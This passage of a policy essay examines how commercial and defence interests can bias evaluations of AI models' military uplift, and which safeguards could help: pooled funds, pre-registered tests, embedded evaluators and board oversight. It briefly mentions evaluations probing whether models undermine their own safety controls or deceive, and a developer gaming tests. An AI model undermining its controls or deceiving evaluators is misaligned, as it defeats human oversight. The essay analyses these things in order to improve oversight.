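Accounting rules allowed other people to prove that Enron's accounts were wrong. At the time, a company could leave certain partnerships off its books only if outside investors had supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. Chewco, an Enron partnership, had less than that. When this came out, Enron had to correct several years of its accounts to include Chewco's debts and losses. The numerical standard did not prevent abuse, since Enron had exploited it for years, but it gave investigators a specific requirement to check the accounts against.

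Gujarat's auditors also had a fixed standard, a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air, and they used the same equipment as the college's checkers. When an auditor's readings differed widely from the checkers' across many factories, the auditor was probably wrong.

Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for military uplift, so two evaluators can choose different baselines and reach very different results without either making an error. Having a second team repeat the evaluation would catch an evaluator who invented the result, but not one who picked a convenient baseline, because the second team would follow the same instructions and get the same answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same flaw, since it requires a correct figure to compare their results with. A developer that can't choose its evaluator could still influence the result by choosing the method.

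The fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, which DeFond and colleagues credit with keeping auditors honest, would also be much weaker for AI evaluators. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor and point to the accounts they relied on, but a town that suffers a drone attack may never learn that the attackers used an AI model, let alone that an evaluator had underestimated it.

Even an accurate evaluation might not change what a developer does. In Gujarat, the regulator had limits to enforce and could shut a factory down. The leading AI developers have set no threshold for conventional weapons, so a developer could release a model without breaking its own policy even if an evaluator reported a large uplift.

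## Which safeguards would reduce the bias, and which exist?

Even if an evaluator finds that a model gives a lot of military uplift, the developer decides what to do about it. Safeguards therefore have to protect the decisions about whether to test for a capability, how to interpret the result, and how to respond. Most proposed safeguards protect only one or two of these.

| Safeguard | Decision it mainly protects | Main cost | Likeliest way to fail |
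|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pay and managers for safety staff | Interpretation | Cash in place of shares | Both teams still work for the same company |
| Thresholds and test plans fixed in advance | Whether to test, and interpretation | Flawed tests are slower to correct | The developer rewrites the rules |
| Disclosure of defence revenue | None directly | Very low | Readers don't know how far to discount the findings |
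| Assigned evaluators paid from a pooled fund | Interpretation | A levy on developers | The developer denies access |
| Embedded evaluators | Interpretation, and partly whether to test | Staff time and a risk of leaks | The developer limits what they may examine |
| A right to publish or to tell legislators | Response | A risk of leaks | Nobody acts on the report |

### Separate pay and managers

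Revenue is less likely to influence safety staff if their pay and promotion don't depend on sales. A developer could bar its sales team from commenting on draft assessments, and stop paying assessors bonuses tied to revenue or release dates.

Shares are a harder problem, because an assessor who owns them loses money if a finding delays a release. Paying each of 50 assessors $300,000 a year in cash instead of shares would cost a developer $15 million a year. The assessors would give up the chance of a large gain, so some of the best might prefer another team.

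Wall Street tried this kind of separation after the dot-com boom. Investment banks employed analysts to advise investors on shares, while bankers at the same firms earned fees from the companies that had issued them. In 2003, ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over the resulting bias, and to stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts at banks with ties to a company were afterwards no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to advise investors to sell. Separating safety assessors from a developer's sales staff may likewise help least with delivering bad news, which is largely the assessors' job.

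Managers would also still set the safety team's budget, so separation does little to protect the decision whether to test.

### Rules fixed in advance

Naming the baseline before testing prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. A useful test plan would list the capabilities to test, the assumed users, the baseline and the result that would cross a threshold. It would also give the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, because a company could register a trial that is too small to find anything.

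Publishing a plan for testing drone guidance might help someone build drones, so the developer could instead publish a "hash", a short code computed from the plan's text. Anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the code, which will not match if even one word has changed. This takes almost no effort, but a developer could write ten plans, publish ten hashes and later reveal only the plan that suited it. An outside body should therefore hold all the plans and check that the developer reports a result for each one.

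The rules also have to stay in force long enough to have an effect, but developers often revise theirs. One compromise would let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but apply a looser one only to models it had not yet started training. A developer that found a flaw in its test would still have to run the test, publish the result and explain why it no longer trusted the method.

Fixed rules about what to test can force a developer to run a test it would rather skip, but only if someone else writes the rules. The rules developers wrote for themselves leave out conventional weapons.

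### Disclosing defence revenue

Disclosure is easy and popular, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Each received advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair.

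If a developer printed its defence revenue on the cover of a safety report, readers, like the estimators, would not know how much to correct for the conflict of interest. They could not tell whether to raise the reported uplift by 5% or double it. The disclosure might also make the staff who wrote the report feel freer to choose a lenient baseline.

The jar experiment isn't an exact comparison, because it was a brief laboratory task, whereas a developer publishes report after report that specialists can compare. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, also found that having to disclose conflicts made advisers more likely to avoid them when they could. Disclosure is probably more useful for evaluators than for developers, because an evaluator can turn down a consulting fee fairly easily, while a developer can avoid defence revenue only by giving up a customer.

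### A pooled fund

The Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool, is the best evidence for taking the choice of assessor away from the company. For AI, a public body could collect a levy from developers, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them by lot. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, enough for four evaluation teams at $5 million each.

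If a public body chose and paid the evaluation team, the developer could not reward a lenient team with more work or threaten to withhold payment. But the public body would also need the power to demand access to the model.

Developers would have reason to influence the body itself, and would want a say in who qualified as an evaluator. The few people who understand both AI and weapons would often have worked for a developer or a defence contractor. Choosing evaluators by lot does little to reduce bias if everyone eligible has those ties.

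### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can see failed tests and internal discussions that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. OpenAI says in its account of its work with external testers that outside assessors help protect it against "self-confirmation". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Anthropic instead gives evaluators access to the information, and they report their conclusions.

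Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text.

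Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So the outside evaluator whose work is closest to military uplift has the weakest right to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

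Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Any embedded team would struggle to be fully independent, since it works in the developer's offices. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success, much as Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also had a consulting business with Enron.

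#### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that the company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's four agreements, announced in November, are narrower than that commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

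Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

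These terms are better than silence because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

He is more doubtful about Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement looks to him like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rules on OpenAI's embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which would help in such a case.

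An embedded team can notice that a developer has skipped a test only if its agreement lets the team look outside its assigned subject. METR's broader access at Anthropic is more promising in this respect than OpenAI's pilot. METR could ask why Anthropic names weapons development in its policy but doesn't test for it, and then publish the answer.

### A right to publish or to tell legislators

A developer can ignore a private warning more easily than a public one. An evaluator's right to publish therefore makes the developer more likely to act on a test result, even though the evaluator has no power over the release. It also protects the evaluator's reputation if the developer later cites the assessment as proof that its model is safe.

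Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A rival could learn a great deal from how a model was trained, but the same details can be essential to judging the model's risks. A person quoted by Reuters said Anthropic became more open as the talks continued. METR's terms suggest that evaluators with a strong reputation can negotiate.

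Congress may be a better audience than the public for a finding that would help an attacker. Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, though their staff need one. Like the Pentagon's weapons testing office, the evaluator could send its full report to Congress. It could give the developer the report at the same time and publish a summary of whether the model had crossed a threshold.

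Congress might do nothing, because members who oversee the armed forces also want them to have the best equipment, and some represent districts that gain from defence spending. A report that arrives after a model's release can't prevent theft or misuse in the meantime, so the evaluator would have to report before the release, not just within a set number of weeks.

### The procurement rule on conflicts

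US procurement law already has a rule for conflicts of this kind. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, requires the official awarding a contract to look for organisational conflicts of interest and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate any serious ones before signing.

Lawyers generally recognise three kinds of conflict of interest in government contracting. A company has unequal access to information if its government work gives it secrets that help it compete for another contract. It creates biased ground rules if it helps write the requirements for a contract that it then bids on. Its objectivity is impaired if the government pays it for a judgment that could help or hurt its other business.

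The consulting firm McKinsey, for example, worked for the Food and Drug Administration while also advising opioid makers that the agency regulated. A congressional investigation found in 2022 that at least 22 of its consultants had worked for both, some at the same time. McKinsey denied that this was a conflict and said it had not advised the agency on particular drugs. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring officials to strengthen the rules on organisational conflicts of interest.

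The four AI contracts of July 2025 could raise all three concerns. The Pentagon may give the developers test problems and threat briefings, which could help them win later work. The developers comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, which could favour their own products. They also forecast the risks of the models they sell, which is close to a textbook case of impaired objectivity. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice describe a wider pattern of industry leaders taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

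#### Does the rule reach prototype agreements?

The conflict-of-interest rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally do not apply to prototype agreements, because these are not procurement contracts under the regulation. Tillipman explains that the two sides negotiate the protections in such an agreement, within the limits of federal law. The Pentagon could include a conflict clause, but the regulation does not require one.

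Congress has applied the procurement integrity law to prototype agreements. The law bans leaks of bidding information and restricts some job talks between officials and bidders. It deals with bribery and favouritism in making awards, so it wouldn't stop a developer from judging its own product.

The conflict rule could apply later if the Pentagon followed a successful prototype with an ordinary production contract. By then the developer might have spent two years learning about the Pentagon's needs and helping to shape its plans.

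The rule has large gaps even for ordinary contracts. It protects the government from biased advice, so it would cover a risk forecast for the Pentagon but not a safety report for the public. A senior official can also waive it in writing if applying it would not be in the government's interest.

Separating teams, the usual remedy, is also weak against impaired objectivity. In a 1995 dispute over a military health contract, the GAO reasoned that separation may stop secrets from spreading but is almost irrelevant when the organisation itself has a stake in the judgment. The same objection applies to developers that rely on separating their sales staff from their safety staff. A better remedy would be to buy the forecasts from someone who does not sell AI models and require developers to answer that forecaster's questions.

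### State bills and the White House accord

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek an assessment, but if several bodies were approved, developers would also have had a reason to pick the most lenient.

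AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let members of the public report misconduct. A register makes it easier to discipline bad auditors, but it doesn't change who hires them. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 would do most to reduce bias in judgments of military uplift if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and if the law's definition of danger included conventional weapons.

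The White House accord of September 2026 is broader but weaker, because it is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six technology companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessment of its "safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and presents the November pilot as part of meeting that commitment.

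An assessor can test safety controls without measuring how much a model would help an army. The controls might work as designed even if the developer has none for military planning because it never considered planning a risk.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays or provides support? | Does it cover military capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic supplies METR's office space and hardware | Chemical and biological weapons; no announced review of conventional ones |
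| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies Apollo's tools and computing | No; it covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| White House accord | The company, in practice so far | The company, in practice so far | Not specifically, as the companies describe it |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from a state-approved list | Probably the developer | Not conventional weapons specifically |
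| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Usually the company that wants the audit | Usually the same company | No; it regulates auditors |

METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Declining payment removes the most obvious financial conflict, but METR still depends on the companies to invite it back.

### Who can overrule a company's own safety bodies?

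If an outside evaluator's report reached a developer's board, the directors would have to decide whether to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual governance structures meant to keep some of this power from investors.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is meant to have five independent trustees (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). They have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). If the trustees thought a military contract was distorting a safety judgment, their main option would be to replace directors, which is a drastic response to one disputed test.

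Shareholders can reportedly overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An early description, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), included a safeguard for shareholders that required a large majority, with the required share growing over time. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described investors' power over the trust as the main difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported finding no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders override the trust. Any such power would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

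The structure Anthropic proposed for its share sale gave insiders more power. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, roughly in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given their shares away gain less personally from a quick release, but they may want their chosen charities to receive more money. The arrangement therefore weakens the financial interest but doesn't remove it.

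Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt the company from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so a senior manager helps choose candidates for the board that supervises management.

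#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. An October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allows the committee to order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own thresholds. On paper, the committee has more power over a single disputed release than Anthropic's trust does.

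The foundation's board appoints the committee, so it could replace members who blocked too many releases. When OpenAI made the agreement, every foundation director also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee's earlier members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. He could judge military questions that few other directors would understand, although he gained his experience working for the military, the customer in these sales.

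The attorneys general give the agreement some force, but OpenAI could ask them to change it. A commentator told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask. California has shown that it is willing to confront OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state sued the company in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control". The case could also make internal documents public, which no board committee is required to do.

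### Two problems with military assessors

#### The customer grants the clearances

An assessor who needs secret information to check a model's advice on missiles must have a security clearance. An agency inside the Pentagon grants most of the clearances held by staff of private organisations. An organisation also needs a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor it before it can get permission to handle secrets. Developers that sell to the Pentagon can find a sponsor more easily than a small nonprofit that criticises them.

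The Pentagon could block an assessor by denying or delaying its security clearance, without questioning its competence. US courts have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since 1988, when the Supreme Court ruled that these decisions belong mainly to the executive branch. A six-month delay would often be enough, because the developer might release the model before the assessor was cleared.

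Congress could reduce this dependence by using people whose access doesn't depend on the Pentagon's goodwill. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances, and its laboratories have extensive weapons expertise. The GAO's auditors already handle classified information and report to Congress. Either could check the classified parts of a test while an independent team did the rest with public information. A separate panel could review clearance refusals and send its reasons to a congressional committee.

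Many tests should need no secrets. Evaluators could give participants an invented country, an invented army and a map of a real road network. The test would be less realistic, but outsiders could repeat it. Evaluators could then use the secret checks mainly to find out whether performance on the invented task predicts performance on real ones.

#### The government may want the capability

A government tester doesn't depend on a developer for income, but it may still have an interest in the result. If it finds that a model is excellent at planning attacks, its colleagues may want to use the model rather than have the developer restrict it. They might also classify the finding to hide the capability from rivals, which would leave the public without a warning.

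Cybersecurity offers a precedent. For years, the National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret because it was useful for spying. The agency warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after losing control of its hacking tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited the flaw, and attackers used it in May to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair by then, but many organisations had not installed it. The agency understood the flaw very well, but it had to weigh its own use of the tool against the danger to everyone else.

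The US government's process for deciding which software flaws to reveal includes both departments that want to repair the flaws and agencies that want to exploit them. A similar panel for AI could include civilian agencies responsible for public safety and give them equal access to the test results. The National Security Agency helps run the process for software flaws, so an AI version would need a more neutral administrator.

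An evaluator from an allied country would have less reason to protect the Pentagon's plans, and might care more about armed groups that threaten only its region. But its government would probably want the same capability. Government testers also need the developer's cooperation when a model is proprietary. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon gets enough data to monitor the systems it buys.

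### The planning task under the strongest safeguards

In the planning-task example, a developer could advertise a 60% reduction in planning time and put a 6% reduction in its safety report. The strongest combination of safeguards would remove most of the developer's freedom to choose which figure to report where. Before the developer finished training the model, a regulator would specify two users, a hostile army with skilled planners and an armed group without any. It would also set two baselines, no AI and the chatbots available on a particular date. The regulator would require extra safeguards if either user saved at least half its planning time compared with no AI.

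A pooled fund would assign an evaluator, who would work inside the developer with the best available version of the model. A second team would repeat a random 20% of the tests. The evaluator would report every result to the regulator and a congressional committee, and publish whether the model had crossed the threshold. Independent directors with a duty to the public would have to approve the developer's response.

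The developer could still mention the 6% figure, but the 60% figure would trigger the rule. If another team chose the participants and reran some of the tests, the chance of catching a crude misstatement would probably exceed 32%, the point at which understating uplift no longer benefits the developer in the payoff model.

Other errors would remain. To stand in for the hostile army's planners, the evaluator might use retired officers who had not planned a brigade's movement for years. If they took 12 hours without AI and 7 with it, the reduction would be:

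(12 − 7) ÷ 12 ≈ 42%

The model would fall below the threshold even though it would cut a skilled staff's time by 60%. Chance could also put it below the threshold. If the study's estimate had a standard error of 8 percentage points, a model with a true reduction of 60% would score below 50% about 11% of the time.

The choice of test tasks would also matter. A developer that knew the test involved moving a brigade might train its model to refuse such requests, while leaving it able to coordinate drones or find weak points in a power grid. The regulator could keep the exact tasks secret and change them often, but someone would still have to decide which military skills to test. The Pentagon would be the obvious adviser, but it might prefer not to draw attention to skills it was buying.

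After the model crossed the threshold, the developer would propose safeguards. The evaluator could measure how often disguised requests got past them, but the directors would still have to decide how many such failures were acceptable and how many ordinary customers to inconvenience. The safeguards also would not address misuse by the Pentagon's own personnel, who would probably keep their access.

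Revenue could also influence the rules before any test began. To protect the $2 billion at stake in the payoff model, the developer could lobby the regulator to raise the threshold for requiring safeguards from a 50% reduction to 65%. The evaluator would then accurately report the 60% reduction, and the developer could release the model without delay.
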